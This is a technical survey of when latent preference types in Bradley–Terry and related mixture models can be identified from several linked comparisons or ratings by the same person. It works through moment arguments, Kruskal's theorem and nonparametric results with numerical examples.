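# Recovering latent preference types from repeated comparisons by the same person

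## Latent preference types and what a second judgment from the same person reveals

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person prefers. Psychologists, sports analysts and students of voting have long used these comparisons, partly because people rank things more consistently than they score them. One filmgoer may rate three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 while another rates the same films 7, 8 and 9, but both rank them in the same order. With enough comparisons, an analyst can build one ranking of all the options.

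A single ranking is a poor summary when people disagree systematically. If half of a population much prefers option a to option b and the other half feels the reverse, the pooled answers show a tie even though nobody is indifferent. Statisticians describe such a population with latent types, which are unobserved groups whose members share the same choice probabilities. Whether an analyst can infer these groups from the answers alone depends heavily on having records that link several judgments to the same person.

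Preference types are useful in several fields. A recommendation service can find the type that best fits a customer's past choices and suggest what that type likes, which is the use *What's Your Choice?* (Ammar, Oh and colleagues, 2014) has in mind. A marketing department needs to know whether a brand's 50% share means that every shopper is indifferent or that two segments each insist on a different brand. In elections, a single central ranking of the candidates can misrepresent a divided public, a case that *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2022) mentions alongside film preferences. Developers of large language models ask annotators which of two responses is better and commonly fit one shared reward function (a formula that scores responses) to everyone's answers, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. A shared function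 cannot represent groups with opposite tastes.

### The model and its notation

Much of the work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. The model gives every item i a positive score w_i, and item i beats item j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). An item with score 3 therefore beats an item with score 1 three times out of four. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between scores, so analysts fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the first item's score to 1. The model approaches a strict ranking as these ratios grow. With scores of 1,000,000, 10,000, 100 and 1, a person picks the higher-scored item in any pair at least 99% of the time. With more than two options, people pick each one with probability proportional to its score, and the model is called multinomial logit.

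A single set of scores can match a population's choices between every pair of options and still mispredict its choices among three. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, describe researchers choosing where to submit a paper. Suppose 60% work on computer vision and always choose the vision conference, CVPR, when it is available. The other 40% never choose it and split evenly between two machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR. Without CVPR, the vision researchers also split evenly between those two. Scores of 3 for CVPR and 2 for each of the others then reproduce every two-way choice: 60% choose CVPR over either alternative, and half choose each of the others when CVPR is absent. When all three are available, the same scores predict that 3/7 of the researchers, about 43%, will choose CVPR, but 60% actually do.

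The mixed logit model, which dates from 1980, gives each of r preference types its own scores for the items. Type k makes up a share q_k of the population, and the shares add up to one. The n items form n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, of which a study uses N. The study recruits m people and collects ℓ judgments from each, where a judgment is one person's answer to one comparison.

The model assigns each person a type at random, type k with probability q_k. The person then answers ℓ comparisons, all with the scores of that type. Given a person's type, their answers are independent, so one answer carries no further information about another. Much of what follows depends on this assumption of conditional independence, which real annotators can violate. Even under this assumption, mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are "notoriously difficult to analyze", in the words of Fang and colleagues.

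### Four items and two populations

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) illustrates the trouble with anonymous answers using two populations that rank four items, a, b, c and d. In population 1, half the people rank a > b > c > d and half rank b > a > d > c. In population 2, half rank b > a > c > d and half rank a > b > d > c. Everyone always answers according to their own ranking. The two populations have no type in common.

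Everyone in both populations prefers a and b to c and d, so the answers for the pairs (a,c), (a,d), (b,c) and (b,d) are unanimous and the same in both. In each population, people split evenly on (a,b) and (c,d). A survey that asks each of a million people to compare one pair will therefore get the same six percentages in both populations, apart from sampling noise.

Asking each stranger to rank three items does not help either, even though a ranking of three contains three comparisons by the same person:

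| Items to rank | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | half a > b > c, half b > a > c | half b > a > c, half a > b > c |
| a, b, d | half a > b > d, half b > a > d | half b > a > d, half a > b > d |
| a, c, d | half a > c > d, half a > d > c | half a > c > d, half a > d > c |
| b, c, d | half b > c > d, half b > d > c | half b > c > d, half b > d > c |

Now suppose one person answers both (a,b) and (c,d). In population 1, everyone who picks a also picks c, and everyone who picks b also picks d. In population 2, those who pick a pick d, and those who pick b pick c. One person's two answers therefore identify the population, which a million anonymous responses could not do.

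Only one combination of two questions works here, (a,b) with (c,d). The six pairs make 15 possible combinations of two. Twelve of them share an item, so they involve only three items and the table already rules them out. The other two, (a,c) with (b,d) and (a,d) with (b,c), fail because everyone answers them the same way.

Mao and Wu proved that two linked comparisons per person suffice for any population of two fixed rankings, whatever the number of items or the shares, while rankings of three items do not suffice once there are four or more items. The first result relies on a signature, a pair on which the two rankings disagree. Each person compares the signature pair and some other pair (i,j). The first answer identifies the person's type, and the second gives that type's order of i and j. Repeating this for every pair (i,j) yields both rankings, and the split on the signature pair yields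 the shares. More types can require more than two judgments per person, and Ammar and colleagues constructed look-alike populations of the same kind for larger numbers of items and types.

### First moments and linked moments

Real people waver, so a study has to work with averages. Code an answer as x_e = +1 if the person picks the first-named item of pair e, and as −1 otherwise. For the pair e = (i,j), members of type k then give an average answer of

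P_ke = (w_ki − w_kj)/(w_ki + w_kj),

where w_ki is the score that type k attaches to item i. These numbers form a matrix P with one row per type and one column per pair. A moment is the average, over the population, of a product of one person's answers, and the first three orders are:

- first moment, one answer: Σ_k q_k P_ke
- second moment, two answers by the same person: Σ_k q_k P_ke P_kf
- third moment, three answers by the same person: Σ_k q_k P_ke P_kf P_kg

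The products rely on conditional independence, which makes the average of x_e x_f within a type equal to the average of x_e times the average of x_f.

Anonymous data supply first moments only. Two linked judgments per person add the second moments, three add the third, and so on up to order ℓ. If a type may have any choice probabilities at all, first moments can never reveal the types, because a single type whose probabilities equal the population averages reproduces every one of them. Second moments are harder to imitate. With two types, the second moment minus the product of the two first moments comes to

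q_1 q_2 (P_1e − P_2e)(P_1f − P_2f).

This covariance is zero if the types agree on either pair, which is why 14 of the 15 combinations above failed. For (a,b) and (c,d), it equals +1 in population 1 and −1 in population 2.

The same thing happens with noisy answers and finite scores. Chierichetti and colleagues construct two populations, each with two types of equal size. Everyone gives every item from the third onwards a score of 1. In the first population, one type gives items 1 and 2 a score of t and the other gives both a score of 1/t. In the second, one type gives item 1 a score of t and item 2 a score of 1/t, and the other type does the reverse. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If t = 9 and one person compares item 1 with item 3 and then item 2 with item 3, the second moment is +0.64 in the first population, −0.64 in the second,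 and 0 among indifferent people. The person's two answers about item 3 match 82% of the time in the first population, 18% in the second, and 50% among indifferent people.

Anonymous choices can sometimes replace linked judgments if people choose from sets of three items as well as pairs. Chierichetti and colleagues show that these choices together determine any mixture of two equally large types with positive scores. (This result does not cover the four-item example, because its rankings correspond to infinite score ratios.) They also give a counterexample for types of unequal size, using two populations in which everyone gives every item except item 1 a score of 1. In the first population, two thirds of the people give item 1 a score of 4/9 and one third give it 64. In the second, two thirds give it a score of 4 and one third never choose it. Item 1 wins 8/15 of the two-way choices and 4/9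 of the three-way choices in both populations. Linked judgments still distinguish the populations, because a person who compares item 1 with two different items picks it both times with probability 38.6% in the first and 42.7% in the second.

### What "identifiable" means

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, here the shares and each type's scores, apart from the naming of the types. The data can't determine the names because swapping the labels of two types, along with their shares and scores, leaves every probability, and so every prediction, the same. There are r! ways to label r types, or six for three types. A researcher who compares two fits therefore has to match up their types first.

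Identifiability concerns what can be recovered from unlimited data, regardless of how many people a study needs or how hard the computation is. It also depends on the data's format, so the same population can be unidentifiable from anonymous comparisons but identifiable once each person's answers are linked.

Often one can prove only a weaker property, generic identifiability. A model is generically identifiable if it is identifiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the parameters has zero probability of landing in. Similarly, two random lines in a plane cross at exactly one point unless they are parallel, which has probability zero.

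Anonymous comparisons can do more under this weaker standard than the examples suggest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable from single comparisons when there are at least five items. Counting unknowns makes the number five plausible. With n items, two types have 2(n − 1) free scores and one free share, so four items give seven unknowns but only six pairwise probabilities, while five items give nine unknowns and ten probabilities. This count alone does not prove identifiability. For five items, the proof uses computer algebra to check one particular set of scores, for which the equations have exactly two solutions, the true mixture and its relabeled copy. A general theorem then extends this result to almost all other parameter values, and induction extends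 it to larger n.

The theorem relies on the Bradley–Terry formula and on exact knowledge of the probabilities, and it covers only two types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that practitioners can reasonably assume the exceptional cases do not occur, which seems fair for most of those cases. But one family of exceptions consists of two camps with opposite tastes, just the sort of population in which someone would look for types. If the second type's scores are the reciprocals of the first type's, then P_2e = −P_1e for every pair, and the first moment is (q_1 − q_2)P_1e. When the camps are equally large, this is zero for every pair, whatever the scores.

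An almost even split is nearly as bad. With camps of 51% and 49%, no pair can differ from 50–50 by more than one percentage point, and reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 anonymous answers on a pair. But the covariance between two linked answers is 4 q_1 q_2 P_1e P_1f, which is largest when the camps are equal.

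## How many judgments per person make the types identifiable

Two answers per person can prove that a population contains different types, but many sets of types usually fit those answers equally well. A third answer per person is enough to identify the types if there are two. With more types, the number of answers needed depends on the study's design, especially on whether everyone compares the same pairs.

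### What two judgments leave open

Suppose a population has two types, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the comparisons cover three pairs of items. Members of the first type pick the first-named item with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and members of the second type with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. (A win probability p is the average answer P rescaled from [-1, 1] to [0, 1], so p = (1 + P)/2.) If each person answers two of the three pairs, unlimited data determine the three averages, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and the three covariances, 0.084 (first and second pairs), 0.0504 (first and third) and 0.036 (second and third).

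A population split into equal halves produces the same averages and covariances if one half has win probabilities of about 0.963, 0.845 and 0.727 and the other half has 0.277, 0.355 and 0.433. Many other populations do too. Let μ be the vector of averages and v the vector with entries √(q_1 q_2)(p_1e − p_2e), here (0.343, 0.245, 0.147). The covariances determine v up to its sign. If the first type has share s, then the types μ + v√((1 − s)/s) and μ − v√(s/(1 − s)) reproduce every average and covariance. All their probabilities stay between 0 and 1 for any s from 45% to 76%, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which type is the majority.

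For r types, let A be the matrix whose row for type k is √q_k followed by √q_k P_ke for every pair e. The matrix AᵀA contains all the first and second moments. For any rotation R, (RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA, so the rotated rows describe other types with the same moments. Second moments therefore determine the types only up to a change of basis. Rotations in r dimensions have r(r − 1)/2 free angles, so there is one for two types and six for four. If the original shares are positive and the original probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the same is true after any small enough rotation.

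This proviso explains why Mao and Wu could recover two fixed rankings from two judgments per person. For people with fixed rankings, win probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, and any change in the shares would push one type's probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### How a third judgment fixes the basis

Now suppose everyone answers all three pairs, and an answer is 1 if the person picks the first-named item and 0 otherwise. The left half of this table gives the share of the population with each combination of answers to the first two pairs. The right half gives the share of the whole population that has that combination and also answers 1 on the third pair.

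| | Everyone, answer 2 = 1 | Everyone, answer 2 = 0 | Answer 3 = 1, answer 2 = 1 | Answer 3 = 1, answer 2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 = 1 | 0.456 | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.098 |
| Answer 1 = 0 | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.072 | 0.098 |

If T is the left 2×2 table and T_1 is the right one, the product T_1T⁻¹ has rows (0.7086, −0.0771) and (0.0343, 0.3914). Its trace is 1.1 and its determinant is 0.28, so its eigenvalues solve x² − 1.1x + 0.28 = 0. The eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.4, which are the two types' win probabilities on the third pair.

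The eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Each gives one type's probabilities of answering 1 and 0 on the first pair. The average of answer 1 then gives the shares, because 0.62 = 0.9q_1 + 0.2(1 − q_1) implies q_1 = 0.6. Two linear equations, one for the average of answer 2 and one for the top-left entry of T, give the remaining probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3.

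The method relies on a person's answers being independent given their type. Let U be the matrix whose rows are the types' probabilities for the first answer, and V the same for the second answer. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the types' shares and C the diagonal matrix of their win probabilities on the third pair. Then T = UᵀDV and T_1 = UᵀDCV, so T_1T⁻¹ = UᵀC(Uᵀ)⁻¹. Many choices of U, D and V reproduce T, but a change of basis that also fits T_1 must keep C diagonal. If the entries of C differ, only reordering and rescaling the types remain possible, and the scale is fixed because probabilities sum to one. The population with equal halves has the same T, but its T_1 differs and yields eigenvalues of 0.727 and 0.433. The two populations are still hard to tell apart in a finite sample, because 31.2% of people answer 1 on all three pairs in the original population and 31.7% do in the one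 with equal halves.

The types must differ on all three pairs. If they agree on the first or second pair, T has no inverse. If they agree on the third, T_1 is a multiple of T, so every vector is an eigenvector.

Allman, Rhodes and colleagues (2014) set out this procedure for any number of types, r, in *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables*, and note that researchers had rediscovered its central idea several times. Answers 1 and 2 must each have at least r possible outcomes, and the rows of U and of V must be linearly independent. No two types may have the same probabilities for answer 3. A pairwise comparison has only two outcomes, so with three or more types the analyst has to combine comparisons into answers with more outcomes.

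### Kruskal's theorem and composite answers

The standard tool for showing identifiability is a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Suppose each person gives three answers, each with any number of possible outcomes. Each answer has a matrix with one row per type, listing that type's outcome probabilities. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some set of k rows be independent, so it can be larger. For example, if two of three types have identical rows, the rank can be 2 but the Kruskal rank is 1.

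Kruskal proved that if the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then the table of joint probabilities determines all three matrices, apart from the order and scale of their rows. As in the example, the scale drops out because probabilities sum to one, so the types are identifiable as long as every share is positive. Two types need ranks of 2, 2 and 2, which is the requirement that they differ on all three pairs. The eigenvalue procedure handles ranks of r, r and at least 2. The theorem also covers cases such as four types with ranks of 4, 3 and 3, although known proofs of the full theorem provide no recipe for computing the types.

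The matrix for a single comparison has two columns, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. Three comparisons therefore total at most 6, which is enough for only two types. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) avoids this limit by treating several answers as one. Suppose each person answers five pairs. Answers 1 and 2 form a composite answer with four outcomes, answers 3 and 4 form another, and answer 5 stands alone. By conditional independence, a type with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the first two pairs has probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 for the four outcomes of the first composite. Sums of these recover the separate probabilities, for example 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9.

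A composite of k comparisons has 2^k outcomes, and for almost all win probabilities its Kruskal rank is the smaller of r and 2^k. With k = ⌈log2 r⌉, meaning log2 r rounded up, two composites reach rank r each. One further comparison adds 2, for a total of 2r + 2. So

ℓ = 2⌈log2 r⌉ + 1

judgments per person are enough for generic identifiability when everyone answers the same distinct pairs. Doubling the number of types costs just two more judgments per person.

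The claim holds for "almost all" matrices because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. The rows of a matrix are linearly dependent only if certain determinants are zero, and these determinants are polynomials in the win probabilities. One matrix with nonzero determinants is therefore enough to prove the claim for almost all matrices, and Allman and colleagues built one from powers of distinct prime numbers.

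Some exceptions remain however many pairs each person judges. If two types agree on every pair but one, all of a person's answers are independent of each other, so we can learn only the averages from the data.

Identifying the types takes fewer judgments when each question has more options. If each question has κ options and each type can choose them with any probabilities, 2⌈log_κ r⌉ + 1 judgments are generically enough to identify r types. Three judgments are then enough for four types when questions have four options, compared with five when they have two. With answers on a continuous scale, three judgments can identify any number of types if the types' answer distributions are linearly independent.

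### Goodman's example

With r types and ℓ comparisons, the unknowns are rℓ win probabilities and r − 1 free shares, while the 2^ℓ answer patterns supply 2^ℓ − 1 free probabilities. For 16 types, this count allows as few as seven judgments, while the theorem's formula gives nine. Counting unknowns does not replace the theorem, but the formula may not be the best possible.

The types can also be unidentifiable when the model has fewer unknowns than free pattern probabilities. The statistician Leo Goodman found this in 1974 for three types and four judgments, where the model has 14 unknowns and 15 free pattern probabilities. The distributions that this model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so a typical population of three types belongs to a continuous family of populations that all produce the same pattern probabilities.

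The missing dimension comes from constraints that the count ignores. The 16 pattern probabilities form a 4×4 table, with the outcomes of answers 1 and 2 down the side and those of answers 3 and 4 across the top. Each type contributes a product of a column and a row, so with three types the table has rank at most 3 and its determinant is zero. The other two ways of pairing the four answers give two more zero determinants, but one of the three conditions follows from the other two. The two remaining constraints reduce the 15 free probabilities to 13 dimensions. Three types therefore need a fifth judgment, which matches the formula.

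Having as many free probabilities as unknowns does not guarantee that the types are identifiable. Allman and colleagues (2014) examined a model with two types and four answers in which the first answer directly influences the other three, so the answers are not independent given a person's type. The model has 15 unknowns and 15 free probabilities, but a typical distribution of answers fits two different populations, each of which also has a copy with the type labels swapped.

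### When people answer different pairs

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* analyzes a design in which each person answers ℓ pairs drawn at random from the N pairs in use, so nobody has to answer every pair. When each person answers three, different people cover different triples of pairs, and their combined answers supply the third moment for every triple.

Kruskal's theorem shows when this is enough. To apply it, we divide the N pairs into three blocks. For each block, we write a matrix with one row per type, consisting of a 1 followed by that type's average answers P_ke to the pairs in the block. We then build a three-way table in which each entry is the product of one entry from each matrix, all from the same type's row, averaged over the types with weights q_k. An entry in the table is a third moment if all three factors are average answers, a second moment if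 one factor is the leading 1, and a first moment if two are. Three linked judgments per person therefore fill in the whole table, however large the blocks are.

The theorem applies to any three matrices, whether or not they contain probabilities, and the leading 1s fix the scale of the rows. If the rows are linearly independent in two of the blocks, and no two types have identical rows in the third, the Kruskal ranks sum to at least 2r + 2. The types are then identifiable from three judgments per person, for any r. A matrix with r independent rows needs at least r columns, so each of the two larger blocks needs r − 1 pairs. The third block needs only one, so the argument uses 2r − 1 pairs. With three types, there are five pairs, and each person answers three of them.

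Adding another pair h requires no extra judgments per person, because its first moment and its second moments with the r − 1 pairs of one large block give r linear equations for the r unknown values P_kh.

Because of the leading 1, linear independence means that no type's answers are a weighted average of the other types' answers, where the weights sum to one and may be negative. Real populations could plausibly break this condition, for example if a moderate type's average answer to every pair lies halfway between those of two opposed types. The three types then lie on a line, with average answers a_e + t_k b_e, where t_k is type k's position. The average of a product of ℓ answers is a polynomial of degree ℓ in t_k, so ℓ judgments per person determine only the first ℓ moments of the positions. Since r types on a line have r positions and r − 1 free shares, or 2r − 1 unknowns, three types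 need five judgments per person. Four types need seven, two more than the generic count for a study in which everyone answers the same pairs.

The algorithm in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* requires the table of second moments to have rank r. This somewhat stronger condition is equivalent to the rows being linearly independent without the leading 1s. Two camps with exactly opposite tastes violate it, because P_2e = −P_1e makes one row a multiple of the other. Three linked judgments still identify the camps, even when they are equally large, if people have a preference on each of the three pairs and the analyst also uses the first moments.

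### When people answer one question repeatedly

At the other extreme, a study could ask each person the same question ℓ times. Only the number of times the person picks the first-named item then matters, and the data determine the population averages of p, p², …, p^ℓ, where p is a person's probability of picking that item. There are again 2r − 1 unknowns: the r win probabilities and r − 1 free shares.

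*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2r − 1 answers per person are always enough to identify r different types, whatever kind of answer people give, if each person's answers are independent and come from the same distribution. It also proves that, for every r, 2r − 2 answers per person are not enough for some populations. W. R. Blischke had found the same threshold in 1964 for repeated yes-or-no answers.

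Four answers per person can be too few to identify three types. In one population, 1/16 of the people never pick item a over item b, 10/16 pick it 40% of the time, and 5/16 pick it 80% of the time. In another, 5/16 pick it 20% of the time, 10/16 pick it 60% of the time, and 1/16 always pick it. If each person is asked four times, 14.4% of people in both populations pick a every time, and every other count is also equally common in both. If each person is asked five times, 10.88% pick a every time in the first population and 11.12% in the second. The results for four answers match because the chance of each count is a polynomial of degree four in the probability of picking a. The binomial coefficients 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, applied with alternating signs to six evenly spaced probabilities, cancel every polynomial of degree four or less.

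The repeated design works for any types that differ on the question. But it reveals the types' preferences on only one pair, and people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which breaks conditional independence.

Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, found a rule that connects the repeated question with the different triples. Suppose each judgment is an independent draw from the person's type, as when a study picks one of the N pairs at random each time. If every set of k types has linearly independent answer distributions, the population is identifiable when

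(k − 1)ℓ ≥ 2r − 1.

Any two different types are independent, so k is at least 2 and 2r − 1 judgments are enough, as with the repeated question. If all r types are independent, then k = r and three judgments are enough. Five types need nine judgments if k = 2, five if k = 3 and three if k = 4. The rule cannot be improved, because for every combination of r, k and ℓ that violates it, some population with that k is not identifiable. With N pairs, k is at most N + 1, so a study with only two pairs needs at least five judgments per person to guarantee that five types can be recovered.

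| Types | Same distinct pairs: minimum by counting unknowns | Same distinct pairs: sufficient generically | Different triples, independent types | One question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 (fails) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 31 |

All these counts assume that the analyst knows r, or at least knows that there are no more than r types. One more judgment per person can remove this assumption. With four independent judgments instead of three for linearly independent types, or 2r instead of 2r − 1 for arbitrary types, no other mixture with any number of types fits the data.

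Some estimation methods use only averages over triples of judgments. Even with ten judgments per person, such a method may also discard the information that identifies the types. Vandermeulen and Scott suspected that methods that break larger groups of observations into pairs or triples lose information in this way, and this does happen with the types on a line.

### Do the results hold for Bradley–Terry types?

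The generic results for a study in which everyone answers the same pairs allow each type to have any win probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Two numbers therefore determine all three probabilities, so Bradley–Terry types form a surface of measure zero in the space of all types. A theorem that permits exceptions of measure zero might then fail for every Bradley–Terry population.

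*Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) gives an example from a neighboring field, diagnostic tests for several hidden yes-or-no traits in which exactly two questions measure each trait. The model is generically identifiable, meaning identifiable for almost all parameter values, but identification fails if the traits are statistically independent of each other. A researcher who assumes independence because it seems natural would therefore be working only with the exceptions.

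The problem does not arise for Bradley–Terry types when the pairs form a graph without cycles, where each item is a point and each pair in use is a line. Any odds on the lines are then possible, because we can give one item a score of 1, follow the lines outward, and choose each new item's score to match the odds on the line leading to it. The Bradley–Terry types therefore fill the whole space of win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. With the first score fixed at 1, the log odds are an invertible linear function of the remaining log scores, so a set of measure zero in one space has measure zero in the other, and the generic results carry over unchanged.

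In the worked example, let the three pairs be (a,b), (b,c) and (c,d). The first type's win probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give odds of 9, 4 and 7/3, so its scores for a, b, c and d are 84, 28/3, 7/3 and 1. The second type's scores are 1/14, 2/7, 2/3 and 1. Three judgments per person therefore also let us predict comparisons that nobody made. Item a beats item d 98.8% of the time among the first type and 6.7% of the time among the second. These predictions require a connected graph, because no answers relate the scores in one disconnected piece to those in another.

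Negative results also carry over on such graphs. Three Bradley–Terry types are not identifiable from the four pairs in a chain of five items, for the same reason as in Goodman's example. If the four pairs instead form a loop through four items, the types have only nine free scores and two free shares. These 11 unknowns fit within 13 dimensions, so Goodman's example no longer rules out identifiability, but the general theorem does not establish it either.

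For graphs with cycles, checking Kruskal's condition numerically at one set of scores can be enough to show that it holds for almost all scores. Substituting w_i/(w_i + w_j) for the win probabilities and clearing the denominators turns the determinants behind the Kruskal ranks into polynomials in the scores. If the condition holds at one set of scores, the relevant polynomials are not identically zero, so they are nonzero for almost all scores.

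Consider four types and four items, with everyone answering (a,b), (c,d), (a,c), (b,d) and (a,d). Five pairs among four items necessarily contain cycles. Try these scores:

| Type | a | b | c | d | Probability that a beats d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6/7 |

Five judgments per person identify almost every population of four Bradley–Terry types on the items a, b, c and d. The answers to (a,b) and (c,d) together form one composite answer with four possible outcomes. In one example, types 1 and 2 pick a over b half the time and types 3 and 4 two thirds of the time, while types 1 and 3 pick c over d half the time and types 2 and 4 three quarters of the time. The 4×4 matrix of outcome probabilities has determinant 1/576, so its Kruskal rank is 4. The composite of (a,c) and (b,d) has the same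 matrix. The types all differ on (a,d), so its matrix has Kruskal rank 2. The three ranks sum to 10, which is what Kruskal's theorem requires for four types. Because the condition holds in this example, it holds for almost every such population.

The first three rows of the table also establish identifiability for the design with different triples. The five pairs split into three blocks: {(a,b), (c,d)}, {(a,c), (b,d)} and {(a,d)}. In both larger blocks, the three types have the rows (1, 1/2, 1/2), (1, 1/2, 3/4) and (1, 2/3, 1/2), where the last two entries are win probabilities. These rows are linearly independent, and the three types differ on (a,d). Almost every population of three Bradley–Terry types is therefore identifiable when each person answers three of the five pairs.

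We have to check Kruskal's condition. Showing that one particular population is identifiable is not enough, because others may not be. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation (1 − tx)x = 0, which has one solution for x when t = 0 and two for every other t. Their proof for anonymous comparisons counts solutions at one set of scores, so it needs an additional condition to exclude points like t = 0.

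## Identification without a logit form: results from panel econometrics

The Bradley–Terry formula yields predictions from few answers, but it can be wrong, and it does not cover ratings or statements about how strongly someone prefers an option. An analyst can drop it and let each type's answers to each question follow any distribution, assuming only that a person's answers are independent given their type. Statisticians call this approach nonparametric. Three answers per person are still usually enough to recover the types. Much of this work comes from econometrics, where panel data cover the same people over several periods and each period supplies one answer.

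### Two types and answers of any kind

Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, started from medical testing. Doctors often have no perfect test for a disease, but they can run several imperfect ones on each patient. The patients form two latent types, ill and healthy, and the test results correspond to a person's judgments.

In a preference version, people rate items as low, middle or high. Let F_jk(x) be the probability that a person of type k rates item j at level x or below, let F_j(x) be the same probability for the whole population, and let Δ_j = F_j1 − F_j2. If each person rates items 1 and 2, unlimited data determine

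C_12(x, y) = P(rating 1 ≤ x and rating 2 ≤ y) − F_1(x)F_2(y) = q_1 q_2 Δ_1(x)Δ_2(y).

This is the covariance between two linked comparisons, extended to every pair of rating levels. It reveals the shapes of Δ_1 and Δ_2, but not how much of the product's size belongs to each item, and not the share q_1. Two numbers therefore stay free. Hall and Zhou proved that the populations consistent with two answers per person generally form a family with two parameters. These three populations belong to one such family (the percentages are for low, middle and high ratings):

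| Population | Share of type 1 | Item 1, type 1 | Item 1, type 2 | Item 2, type 1 | Item 2, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20, 30, 50 | 50, 30, 20 | 20, 30, 50 | 50, 30, 20 |
| B | 50% | 12.5, 30, 57.5 | 57.5, 30, 12.5 | 25, 30, 45 | 45, 30, 25 |
| C | 36% | 15, 30, 55 | 46.25, 30, 23.75 | 15, 30, 55 | 46.25, 30, 23.75 |

In all three populations, 14.5% of people rate both items low, 10% rate item 1 low and item 2 high, and the shares for the other combinations of ratings are also the same. But item 1 separates the types far more than item 2 does in population B, while the two items separate them equally in the other two populations. One type is a minority only in population C.

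A third rating removes both ambiguities. The covariances with item 3 show how large Δ_1 is relative to Δ_2. For the share, take the three events "rating j is at most x_j", subtract from each event's indicator its population probability, and let D be the average product of the three results. Then D = q_1 q_2 (q_2 − q_1)Δ_1Δ_2Δ_3, and the Δs cancel in

D²/(C_12 C_13 C_23) = (q_2 − q_1)²/(q_1 q_2).

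The right side is 0 for equal shares and 0.34 for shares of 36% and 64%, and it rises as the shares become more unequal, so it determines the shares up to the labeling of the types. The calculation fails if one of the covariances is zero at every pair of levels, so Hall and Zhou require every pair of answers to be statistically dependent. With two types, this is equivalent to the earlier requirement that the types differ on every question.

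Hall and Zhou's estimator gives each recorded answer two weights, one per type, and estimates a type's distribution by adding up the weights of the answers in a given range. It chooses the weights and the share of people in each type to bring the implied joint distribution as close as possible to the observed one. With 500 people and three tests, this means fitting 2,995 numbers. The search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so they recommend restarting it from randomly altered values. Under mild conditions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of people, as it does for an ordinary average.

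Hall and Zhou tested the estimator on simulated datasets of 500 people with three normally distributed test results each. One type averaged 0 on every test. The other averaged 0.5, 1 and 2.5 in a hard case and 2, 2.5 and 3 in an easy one. They compared the estimator with maximum likelihood that assumed normal distributions, which was correct here. Maximum likelihood estimated the share of each type with a smaller squared error in the hard case, but the nonparametric estimator did better in the easy one. Maximum likelihood should be more accurate in large samples when its assumed distribution is correct, so the second result may be partly due to the numerical methods used to compute the two fits. Still, dropping the normality assumption lost little accuracy when the types were far apart.

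Hall, Neeman and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric inference in multivariate mixtures*, described the method as implicit and awkward to implement. Zheng and Wu (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Multivariate Mixtures*, proposed writing each type's density as a combination of known basis functions, which leaves only the coefficients to estimate. They assume the analyst already knows the number of types.

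### Any number of types, by cutting the scale

Hall and Zhou saw no straightforward way to extend their result to three or more types, but Allman and colleagues found one. As mentioned earlier, they showed that three answers per person identify any known number of types if the types' answer distributions for each question are linearly independent.

The proof turns a continuous scale into a few bins. Suppose three types place their strength of preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefers the second item) to 1 (strongly prefers the first). The probability of an answer at or below t is t for the first type, t² for the second and t³ for the third. A single cut at 1/2 gives only two bins, too few for three independent rows. Cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 give these probabilities:

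| Type | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/27 | 9/27 | 9/27 |
| 2 | 3/27 | 9/27 | 15/27 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 7/27 | 19/27 |

The matrix has determinant 4/243, so its rows are independent and its Kruskal rank is 3. If the types answer three questions this way, the ranks sum to 9, one more than Kruskal's theorem requires. Three strength ratings are therefore enough to identify three types, whereas plain comparisons would generically require five if everyone answered the same pairs.

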